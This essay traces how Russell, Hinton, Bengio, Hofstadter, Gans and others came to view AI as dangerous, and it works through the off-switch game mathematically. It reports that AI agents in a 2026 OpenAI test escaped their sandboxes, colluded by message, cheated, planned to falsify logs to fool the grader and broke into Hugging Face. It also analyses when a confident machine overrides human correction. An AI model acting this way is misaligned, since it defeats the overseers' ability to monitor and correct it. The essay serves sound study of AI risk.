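Russell and Norvig's textbook came out in late 1994, dated 1995. Russell later put two passages from its closing pages on slides for a lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. In one, he and Norvig recalled a David Lodge novel whose hero embarrasses a panel of literary theorists by asking, "What if you were right?" They thought AI researchers would be just as confused by a question about what would happen if they succeeded. Intelligent computers are clearly more useful than unintelligent ones, they wrote, "so why worry?" In the other, they noted that futurists such as Moravec had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created higher intelligences. Their only comment was "Something to think about, anyway."

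In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview on the website Edge, Russell (2017) remembered his outlook in 1994 as fairly balanced. He expected enormous benefits and possibly mass unemployment. He also saw that control was an issue, because gorillas have not done well out of sharing the planet with a cleverer species, but he did not yet understand exactly why people would fail to control a machine they had designed themselves. He had written a chess program at school in 1975 and had seen *2001*, the film on which Good advised. He called his younger self "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist".

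His research in those years was about what intelligence is. Economists call an agent rational if it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, but no real machine can do that, even at chess. Russell proposed a standard that a machine could meet, which he called bounded optimality. A computer with *k* bits of storage can hold only 2ᵏ different programs, so one of them, or a few that tie, must do best. In symbols, the program to aim for is the *l* that maximizes

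V(*l*, M, E, U),

where V is how well the program does on average, M is the machine, E is the set of situations it will face, and U is the utility function that scores the results. Russell worked on finding *l*. The control problem, as he later came to see it, lies mostly in U, and the formula takes U as given.

He did sometimes raise the larger question. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of success. The source is *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), interview notes by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that was looking into AI.

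The textbook also changed between editions. In the *Philosophical Foundations* chapter of the second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI. In the third edition, published at the end of 2009, they warned that it is hard to give a machine the right utility function. A machine told to minimize human suffering, they wrote, might decide to end the human race, since people will always find some way to suffer. They also referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The central premise of Russell's later warning was therefore in his own textbook about four years before he gave it. But the book has two authors, and the text doesn't show which of them wrote the passage or how much the problem worried him.

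### Dating the change

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalled trying out his ideas "in public for the first time" in a November 2013 talk at Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He asked the audience, mostly retired people, to choose the biggest event in the future of humanity from a list that included a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilization. His own choice was superintelligent AI. He then compared this to an alien civilization announcing its arrival, which he said would cause pandemonium.

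Russell's memory of the first time is slightly wrong. He had already moderated a panel in Beijing at the main international conference on AI, which the Future of Humanity Institute (2013), an Oxford research group, dates to 9 August 2013. His slides for it, *The Future of AI*, said that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last event in human history", the same words he used at Dulwich. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), an account by one of the panelists, adds that Russell put the panel together and resisted her description of its subject as AI ethics. He evidently saw it as part of the field's ordinary technical work. He therefore took the worry to his own profession before the public, which makes it less likely that he was playing to an audience.

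Journalists usually tell a different story. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the decisive moment comes on the Paris Metro in 2014, when Russell, on sabbatical, was on his way to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense "the aggregate quality of human experience", and he wondered how a machine could know what that was. The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty* places the journey on a winter evening.

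The date of the Metro ride is uncertain. In *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville wrote that it took place "nearly 10 years ago". He also described General Sir Nick Carter as head of the British armed forces, a post Carter left in November 2021, which would date the article to before then and the ride to about 2012 or earlier. But "nearly 10 years" is probably loose, and the GiveWell notes fit 2014 better, because at the end of that February Russell had no remedy to offer. He said it was unclear how to write a utility function for a powerful machine, and that teaching it by reward raised the same difficulty, since someone had to decide what to reward. The only model he could suggest was bringing up children, which he called far from perfect. He may already have had the idea, since he told de Quetteville that he "tucked it away", but he was not yet using it.

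The stories are consistent if Russell's worry and his remedy are dated separately. He was publicly worried by August 2013. The Metro ride gave him part of an answer, and some months later he saw how to develop it while talking to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the dangers of AI, at a meeting at the German foreign ministry.

Russell's reasons for becoming worried are harder to date. He told GiveWell that the case for putting the question off was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress had sped up and companies could earn billions from small improvements. In Beijing he had also mentioned an industrial and military race. In his Cambridge lecture, which Chace attended, he spoke of "holy cow!" moments that surprised even experienced researchers. None of these remarks points to a single machine or text. Arguments drove his conversion, and the pace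 of the field contributed. The last steps are well documented, but nobody recorded his move from "something to think about" to alarm.

### Going public

The film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, came out in April 2014. Russell responded with an article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which appeared in The Huffington Post that month and in The Independent on 1 May. The article repeated the line from the Beijing slides almost word for word, along with the comparison with an alien message. The Independent put only Hawking's name in the headline, so many readers took the article for a physicist's opinion, though Russell had written the standard textbook on AI.

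That November Jaron Lanier, who had attacked Joy's forecasts on Edge in 2000, published "The Myth of AI" there. Russell replied with a short essay, "Of Myths and Moonshine". He argued that the danger came from machines making very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that did not quite match what people wanted, not from machines waking up and turning malicious. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

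The anecdote is good evidence that a leading expert can be wrong to say "never", but poor evidence about AI in particular, because experts have also been wrong in the other direction, as Good was when he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Russell said in 2017 that AI would need more than one breakthrough, so he did not expect it to arrive as suddenly as the chain reaction.

In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter. Russell was one of its main promoters and wrote the accompanying list of research problems with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey. Thousands of people signed, including many leading AI researchers. But the letter asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which few engineers would object to, and did not mention extinction. The signatures are therefore weak evidence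 that the field shared Russell's fear, though they made the subject respectable.

Russell also received money for his work on the new subject. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, described him as a board member of the institute and one of its grant recipients. In 2016 he opened a research centre at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. These ties gave him reasons to keep saying that the problem is serious, but they cannot explain why he began, because the Beijing slides predate the grants.

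### What is wrong with a fixed objective

Russell's argument blames the way AI researchers define their goal, including the definition in his own textbook:

1. Researchers count a machine as intelligent if it chooses actions that are likely to achieve its objectives.
2. The objectives come from people, who cannot write down everything they care about.
3. A machine that maximizes an incomplete objective will often push whatever people left out to an extreme, if that improves its score even slightly.
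4. A more capable machine can push harder. It also gains from acquiring resources, as Yudkowsky had argued, and from protecting itself.
5. The better such a machine works, the worse the result may be.

To illustrate the third and fourth steps with numbers, suppose a city spends £100 million a year on roads and parks, and the benefit of each is the square root of the millions spent on it. The city tells a machine to maximise the benefit from roads and forgets to mention parks.

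| Money the machine can move | Roads and parks (£ million) | Benefit from roads | Benefit from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| £20 million | 70 and 30 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| All of it | 100 and 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The weak machine does little harm, and the strong one closes the parks.

The example works only because roads and parks compete for money. If the machine had found a cheaper kind of asphalt, the roads would have improved and the parks would have lost nothing. Greater capability therefore does not always make things worse. The argument is strongest for machines with wide powers, because they are more likely to affect something that people forgot to mention. The city could also look at its empty parks and change the instruction. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view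 that "poorly designed superintelligent machines" would be a serious risk. The claim is hard to dispute in that form, and the main disagreement is over whether people will find the design faults while they can still correct them.

Russell's favourite real example is social media. He told de Quetteville that algorithms that maximize clicks push users towards political extremes, because extremists are easier to predict, and he named the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The evidence is much weaker than his confident account suggests. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that they had switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users saw different posts, but the researchers found no significant change in polarization. The experiment was short and could not measure what the algorithms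 have done to society as a whole, but its results do not support Russell's claim.

Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher, gave Quanta Magazine a more ordinary example. She had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid hitting something like a plastic bag. The car was avoiding collisions, as designed. Engineers can find and fix this mistake because a stopped car is an obvious nuisance, but Russell was worried about mistakes that nobody notices in time.

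Most of the premises were old. Wiener had warned about the purposes given to machines in a 1960 paper that Russell called inspiring. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had pointed out that a machine asked to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might convert the whole planet into a calculator. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003 with a machine that makes paper clips. Russell had known Good's argument for years, and his own textbook had discussed the difficulty of choosing a utility function since 2009.

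Russell came to think that giving a machine any fixed objective was a mistake if the machine treated it as the whole truth, so writing a better objective would not solve the problem. He kept the old definition of intelligence for people but proposed a different standard for machines, calling them beneficial if their actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives.

### A machine that does not know what it wants

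Russell proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them mainly from what people do. Some critics asked what right a scientist had to choose a machine's values. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he answered that he meant preferences of every kind, and that he only wanted machines to "give me the right pizza" and not destroy the human race by accident.

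He had worked out a method for the learning part in 1998, long before he became alarmed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, such as points in a game, and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. In Russell's inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead watches a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person is after. A robot that sees someone put a fork to the left of a plate cannot tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that spot on the table, but a few more demonstrations will settle it. In Russell's later, cooperative version, the person knows that the machine is trying to learn and can help it.

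The uncertainty matters because it gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues proved this for a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

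Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which it is. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The extra 4 is the expected loss that the human prevents. The robot's goal is whatever is best for her, so it leaves the switch alone without being ordered to.

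The same thing happens with any range of possible values *U*, because an informed human replaces every negative value with zero. On average the result is at least as good as acting or doing nothing:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Quanta Magazine gives Russell's example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room, whose value to its owner could be anywhere from −40 to +60. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because the owner would refuse if the value were negative.

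Yoshua Bengio, who began giving his own warnings in 2023, said in the same article that Russell's ideas were making their way into the AI community.

### When the robot stops asking

The proof depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being right. If the robot is sure that the action is good, it expects a payoff of 10 whether it asks or not, so it will act without asking if asking reduces the payoff at all. That is harmless if the action really is good. The simple game also leaves out drawbacks of asking, such as delay. In the first example, a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 4 would make the robot act at once, which is a problem with the fast machines that worried Wiener.

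Human mistakes matter more. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let *r* be the probability that the human makes the right decision about it. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and asking is worth 10(*p* + *r* − 1). For any *p* above one half, asking is better only if *r* is greater than *p*, so the robot defers only while it thinks the human is more likely than it is to be right. With *p* at 0.6, it will consult anyone who is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Once it has learned enough to be 95 per cent sure, it will overrule a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, because acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5.

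Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that human error weakened the result. They studied its effect by assuming that the robot's beliefs followed a bell curve and that the human made fewer mistakes when more was at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Tobias Wängberg and four colleagues solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, and called the original assumptions "typically not realistic".

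This is in tension with Russell's remark, quoted by the UC San Diego Library, that with his model "the better the AI, the better the outcome". If the machine has learned people's preferences correctly, he is right, and people would benefit from its readiness to overrule them. But the off switch protects people least against the most confident machine, so they have to rely on it having learned their preferences correctly.

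The human may also be rational but lack information. Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues examined such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Suppose, for example, that a robot wants to run a program on someone's computer. Only the robot knows whether the program is type A or B, and only the human knows whether the computer is new or old. The four combinations are equally likely, and the robot can communicate only by asking permission.

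| | New computer | Old computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type A | −2 | +6 |
| Type B | +6 | −10 |

If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing from being asked. Her best policy is to say yes on a new computer and no on an old one, which gives an average result of 1. If the robot runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, she can tell from being asked that it is type B, and she answers correctly. The average rises to 2.5. The robot therefore does best by acting without asking her half the time, even though it shares all her aims.

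Ryan Carey made the most damaging criticism in a 2018 paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). He pointed out that the robot's good behaviour depends on programmers having set up its beliefs correctly. Suppose the human in the first example is always right, but a programming error makes the robot put her reliability at 0.5. It then expects only 1 from asking and 2 from acting, so it acts, and it will treat any attempt to stop it as probably a mistake. Russell started from the fact that people cannot state their objectives correctly, and Carey's point is that they may not be able to state the machine's uncertainty correctly either. Stating the uncertainty seems easier, because including the true objective in a wide range of guesses is easier than specifying it exactly. But the range would have to cover everything people might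 want, and nobody knows how to write that down.

In *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell says the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. That alone would not keep it obedient, because a machine can remain unsure and still conclude that it has nothing more to learn from a particular person, just as a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis may not expect the patient's guess to help. Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped start, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

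Russell himself named two other difficulties in the Quanta article. People's behaviour is so far from rational that it may be a poor guide to what they want, and their preferences change. Any system that learns from people will face these problems, so they are not a reason to prefer a fixed objective to his proposal.

### From research to prohibition

In his lecture slides Russell insisted that the goal was "not to stop AI research". In 2014 he had told GiveWell that a dozen researchers could begin to build a technical framework on a retreat of a week or two, and that useful results would take a few more years. The 2016 papers roughly fit that timetable. But the companies that later built the most powerful systems did not adopt the framework. They train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, a method distantly related to inverse reinforcement learning, without building in an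 explicit estimate of what people want or a calculation of when to ask them.

Russell's public demands grew as the systems improved. In March 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, though later that year he told TIME that he was more optimistic than he had been a decade before. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

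## The conversions of 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter

Three well-known scientists began warning people about advanced AI in the spring of 2023, nearly ten years after Russell began doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind deep learning, and they and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and machines that drew many young people into AI.

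All of them had heard the arguments before. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had signed the open letter that Russell promoted in 2015, and Hofstadter had organized the symposium where Joy defended his essay in 2000. But they had never seen a program that could talk sensibly about almost anything. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and it writes by predicting one word after another. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model of this kind trained for conversation, in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

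### Hinton and the joke

Hinton studied psychology at Cambridge and turned to computers to model how people learn, according to a newsletter article, *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. He told a conference in May 2023 that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, MIT Sloan reported.

In 2015, Raffi Khatchadourian of The New Yorker heard Hinton talking to Bostrom at a scientific meeting. Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He thought governments would use it to terrorize people, and admitted that he carried on with his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton compared people to a child trying to control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother, but otherwise less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent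 ones. Hinton therefore already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, but he could live with that because he thought it was at least half a century away.

In March 2023 CBS asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." In May he resigned from Google so that he could speak freely. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months, so the change came no later than early spring.

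The system he named was PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022. Google's researchers made up some jokes and asked PaLM to explain them. In one, Google hires an eloquent whale to help its chip team communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that a pod can be a group of whales or a group of chips. Hinton had regarded explaining a joke as a sign of real understanding, and Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* presents this as the moment he changed his mind.

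PaLM had found a double meaning and explained it in plain words, in a handful of examples that Google chose to publish. ELIZA could never have done this, because the answer depends on knowing something about both whales and computers. Hinton's conclusion that the program understood the joke, at least in some sense, is therefore reasonable. But explaining puns does not show that a program will outdo people in general or harm anyone. The dates also don't quite fit the headline, because Google published the jokes about a year before Hinton spoke out. Either the jokes took a long time to persuade him or something else completed his change of mind.

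### How identical copies pool what they learn

The other reason he gave was that digital networks may learn better than brains do, because identical copies can share what each of them learns. In simplified form it works like this:

1. Engineers load the same network onto many machines, so that every copy has the same weights (connection strengths).
2. Each copy reads different text and calculates how each weight should change to predict that text better.
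3. The machines send one another these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every copy makes the averaged change. The copies are still identical, and each has now learned from all the text.

For a single weight *w* and *n* copies that propose the changes *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the rule is

*w*(new) = *w* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

If one copy's text would raise the weight by 0.04 and another's would lower it by 0.02, both copies raise it by the average, 0.01. With 1,000 machines, the network processes in a day what would take one machine almost three years.

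People cannot share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring, and the strength of a connection in one is meaningless in another, so they have to talk. Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits. If a network has a trillion weights and sends 16 bits for each, one exchange carries 16 trillion bits, as much as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to say that many.

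That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since most of those bits are redundant. Yujun Lin and colleagues showed in 2017 that such exchanges can be compressed by a factor of 270 to 600 with no loss of accuracy. This reduces the 25,000 years to between 40 and 95 years.

Hinton also compared the sizes of brains and neural networks. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and TIME's 2023 profile of him noted that AI systems might reach that number in less than five years. The models of the day had perhaps a hundredth as many, yet they knew far more facts than any person, so Hinton inferred that networks might have a better way of learning than the brain. But the networks also read far more. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 146 million. Meta trained a model released in February 2023 on roughly a trillion, about 7,000 times as many. The network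 therefore stores more in each connection, but the brain learns much more from each word. Hinton's inference is sound about what a network can come to know, but it does not show that a network learns better from the same experience.

Google had been training networks on many machines at once for about ten years, so Hinton already knew the facts about pooling. PaLM and the chatbots made him take those facts seriously. He had assumed that digital networks were an imperfect copy of the brain, and now suspected that they were a different and possibly better design.

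### A shorter timeline

Musto quotes Hinton as saying that he had long thought machines with general human ability were "30 to 50 years away", and that they might now be only five years away. This recollection fits his date of 2070, which was 47 years away in 2023. He told Lazarus that it might be twenty years or five, and wrote on Twitter the same week that he had little confidence in that range.

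Hinton had reason to be modest about his predictions. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ many radiologists and want to hire more.

A change of date alone can turn a calm person into a frightened one. Suppose he believes there is a one in ten chance that machines cleverer than people would lead to catastrophe, and never changes that belief. If he thinks such machines have a 5 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, his estimate of catastrophe in that time is

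0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent.

If he raises the 5 per cent to 80, his estimate becomes 8 per cent, sixteen times as high. Hinton's own numbers were vaguer, but his words in 2015 and 2023 fit this pattern. He was never sure of the outcome. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* describes an interview in which he said that people might be able to keep cleverer machines benevolent, "But maybe not."

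Hinton has campaigned ever since, and the Nobel Prize in Physics that he won in 2024 gave him a larger audience. That December he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In August 2025 he suggested giving machines something like maternal instincts, the exception he had mentioned to Khatchadourian ten years earlier. On a later podcast he challenged listeners to "Name one case where a smarter thing has been controlled by a dumber one." Many people work for less intelligent bosses, but the gap in intelligence is small, and laws and wages keep the arrangement going.

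### Bengio and the argument he already knew

Fortune (2023) reported that Bengio had spoken for years about AI's near-term dangers, such as lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data. He also knew the argument about losing control of AI. He wrote in his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that the topic had interested him for about a decade. In October 2019 he joined a public Facebook exchange in which Russell argued that almost any machine has a reason to protect itself, since a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Bengio asked LeCun what he made of the point, but did not change his own research.

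Bengio explained why in an essay of August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career the results had seemed "so far from human capabilities" that he did not think about how people might misuse them. He called this "wrong and short-sighted" and added that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman machines. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

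ChatGPT triggered Bengio's conversion. According to TIME's profile of him, he had a "visceral" reaction to it, then spent the winter and much of the spring slowly adjusting to the idea that AI might soon surpass people. He told WNYC Studios that the "unexpected and rapid rise" of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 prompted the call for a six-month pause, which he signed in March 2023.

These programs could converse fluently on nearly any subject. Bengio said in May that the latest models already passed the Turing test, in which a person chats by text with a machine and a human and has to say which is which. This was his own judgement, as nobody had yet run the test carefully. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen did so in 2025, judges mistook a newer model, GPT-4.5, for the human 73 per cent of the time. They also mistook ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23 per cent of the time,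 which suggests that the results depend on the judges as well as the machine.

Bengio inferred from the fluency of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that human-level machines were close. Neither system had resisted anyone's control, and his reason to fear human-level machines came from the argument he had known since at least 2019.

Bengio has also described a more personal cause. In later interviews he said that while looking after his small grandson, he realized he could not be sure the boy would have a life in twenty years. His TED talk *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025) opens with a memory of his son learning to read with letter blocks. Concern for his grandson may explain why Bengio acted on an argument he had left alone for years. It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, because his family is much more prominent in his later accounts than in his earlier ones.

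Bengio's own essay is the best source for his state of mind, partly because the press got it wrong. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that. He did tell TIME that it was hard to learn that work he had thought good for humanity might be catastrophic, and he compared it to finding out that he had been building a bomb.

By autumn 2026 Bengio was asking companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. He told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that he "should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier". He now expected trouble sooner still, first because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos, and then because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. His non-profit laboratory, LawZero, has switched to goals it can reach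 sooner and is looking for a training method that does not reward cheating. Bengio compared present methods to paying drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the road, which teaches them where the detectors are.

### Hofstadter and the collapse of a belief

Hofstadter had been wrong about machines before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might well be bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess.

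Hofstadter was afraid of AI long before 2023. In 2014 he told about twenty Google engineers, "I am terrified. Terrified." Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of his who was there, explained in a 2019 book that he feared creativity and feeling would turn out to be easy to produce, not that machines would be malicious. He worried that a simple program writing music like Chopin's would diminish what he most admired in people.

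Meanwhile, Hofstadter continued to dismiss existing programs in print. In The Economist in June 2022, he reported asking GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless".

A year later he told a podcast interviewer that it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He believed that computers would soon leave people behind, and compared their progress to a tsunami that might catch all of humanity off guard. He thought it conceivable that the machines would destroy humanity, and that otherwise they would make it a "small, almost insignificant phenomenon".

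The design of these networks surprised Hofstadter most. Signals in them travel in one direction only, from input to output, and he had believed that thought needed loops, in which a mind turns back on itself. He took the networks' success to mean that the human mind is less complex than he had supposed when he wrote his books. This inference is less well founded than his surprise. Signals do run one way while the network chooses a word, but that word then becomes part of the input for the next one. The program therefore has a loop of a kind, though a much simpler one than he had in mind.

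Hofstadter's case differs from the other two because he feared that machines would make human thought seem trivial, and a program that writes well is already part of that harm. Someone who worries that machines will seize control learns little from such a program.

Hofstadter still did not trust the programs. In a passage that The Decoder (2023) quotes, he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities, and feared that the mistake would undermine the very nature of truth. The two opinions are compatible, since a program can outdo people at many things and still make up dates. His best-known statements are from that summer, and they don't show how he reacted to the events of 2026.

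### LeCun, who saw the same programs

LeCun knew the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio did. He had been a researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto in the 1980s and worked alongside Bengio at Bell Laboratories in the 1990s. ChatGPT did not alarm him, and in June 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people want to dominate one another because evolution made them so, and that machines have no such history. Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which protects itself only in order to finish its errand. LeCun answered on Facebook that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee. He thought only a fool would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that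 engineers could add new terms to the goal if the machine misbehaved.

Samuel took much the same position against Wiener, and both arguments depend on people noticing the mistake in time. LeCun's comparison with aircraft has the same weakness. He told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Jet travel did become extremely safe, partly because investigators learned from crashes. AI could become safe in the same way only if people survive the early accidents and can study them.

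His other reason concerns language. LeCun thinks that programs trained on text will not reach human-level intelligence because most knowledge of the world comes from the senses. In 2024 he worked out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

more than fifty times as much as a large language model reads in training. But children born blind also learn how the world works, so the sheer quantity of visual data cannot be what matters most.

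At least one of LeCun's predictions on this subject has been wrong. In January 2022 he said that no language model would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write that down. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of the year. He dropped the example but kept the theory behind it. His doubts about language models may still prove right, but they concern how soon dangerous machines will come and by what method. They give him less reason to be calm about other methods, including the one he is now working on at his company, AMI Labs.

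Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, had the same training and saw the same programs. LeCun disagreed with the other two mainly about how close the programs were to human ability and whether engineers would find the faults in time.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 machines finally did something alarming. From May, OpenAI was testing agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of cybersecurity puzzles. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer without internet access. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described what followed in an article that The Indian Express reprinted as *Why Hugging Face hack should make you worry more about AI*:

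1. Some of the puzzles were impossible, and the agents looked for ways around them. They found a security flaw that let them reach the internet and one another.
2. More than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on a message board that they had set up themselves.
3. On 8 July they found a way to cheat. They then worried that OpenAI's automatic grader would catch them, and hundreds of them studied how to falsify their logs.
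4. Three days later more than 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn more about the grader.

When the news came out in July, Roose at first thought the incident was "Bad but Probably Not Catastrophic". He changed his mind at the end of August, when OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their reports. For years he had assumed that AI systems would become more virtuous as they became smarter, and that better models in a group would restrain a bad one. The reports described copies of one model talking each other into breaking the rules.

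He is only a partial convert. He was never indifferent, having written in The New York Times in February 2023 that a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot left him "deeply unsettled", and he says that he "upgraded" his worry. His account is useful because it separates his reaction to the headline from his reaction to the details. The same event left him fairly calm in July but frightened him in August, when he learned that the agents had organized themselves and tried to cover their tracks.

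Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is a clearer case. He took the optimistic side in a 2018 column, arguing that a machine with the goal of making paper clips would not build a more powerful machine to help it, because it could not be sure of controlling that machine either. In other work he argued that governments should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, a post of 30 August, Gans (2026) wrote that this argument obliged him to change his mind when the evidence came. After reading the METR and Redwood analysis, he thought "we are at that moment", much sooner than he had imagined.

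Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score, which troubled him. They let the grader run on their work so that hidden programs could report to the other agents whether it had detected the cheating.

Gans meets all three tests for a conversion, and his reason is unusually easy to check because he had said beforehand what would change his mind. The incident shows that copies of one model can cooperate on a large scale without anybody arranging it, though it does not refute his 2018 column, since the agents never built a stronger machine. The copies cooperated by exchanging messages, the slow method humans use, rather than by pooling their weights as in Hinton's argument.

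Other people who spoke up that summer were not converts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were racing to build systems they could not control, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but he has no earlier, calmer opinion on record. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had already signed the call for a pause in 2023. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he called the hack a wake-up call and took some comfort from the thought that the system "was just trying to cheat on a test". The reports that came out afterward partly undercut that comfort, because by the time of the attack the agents already had their answers and were trying to avoid getting caught.

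LeCun remained unconcerned. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents were "totally preventable". Later in October, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) made a similar argument in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He wrote that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly, and that panicked observers had uncritically accepted the industry's own story about how powerful its products are.

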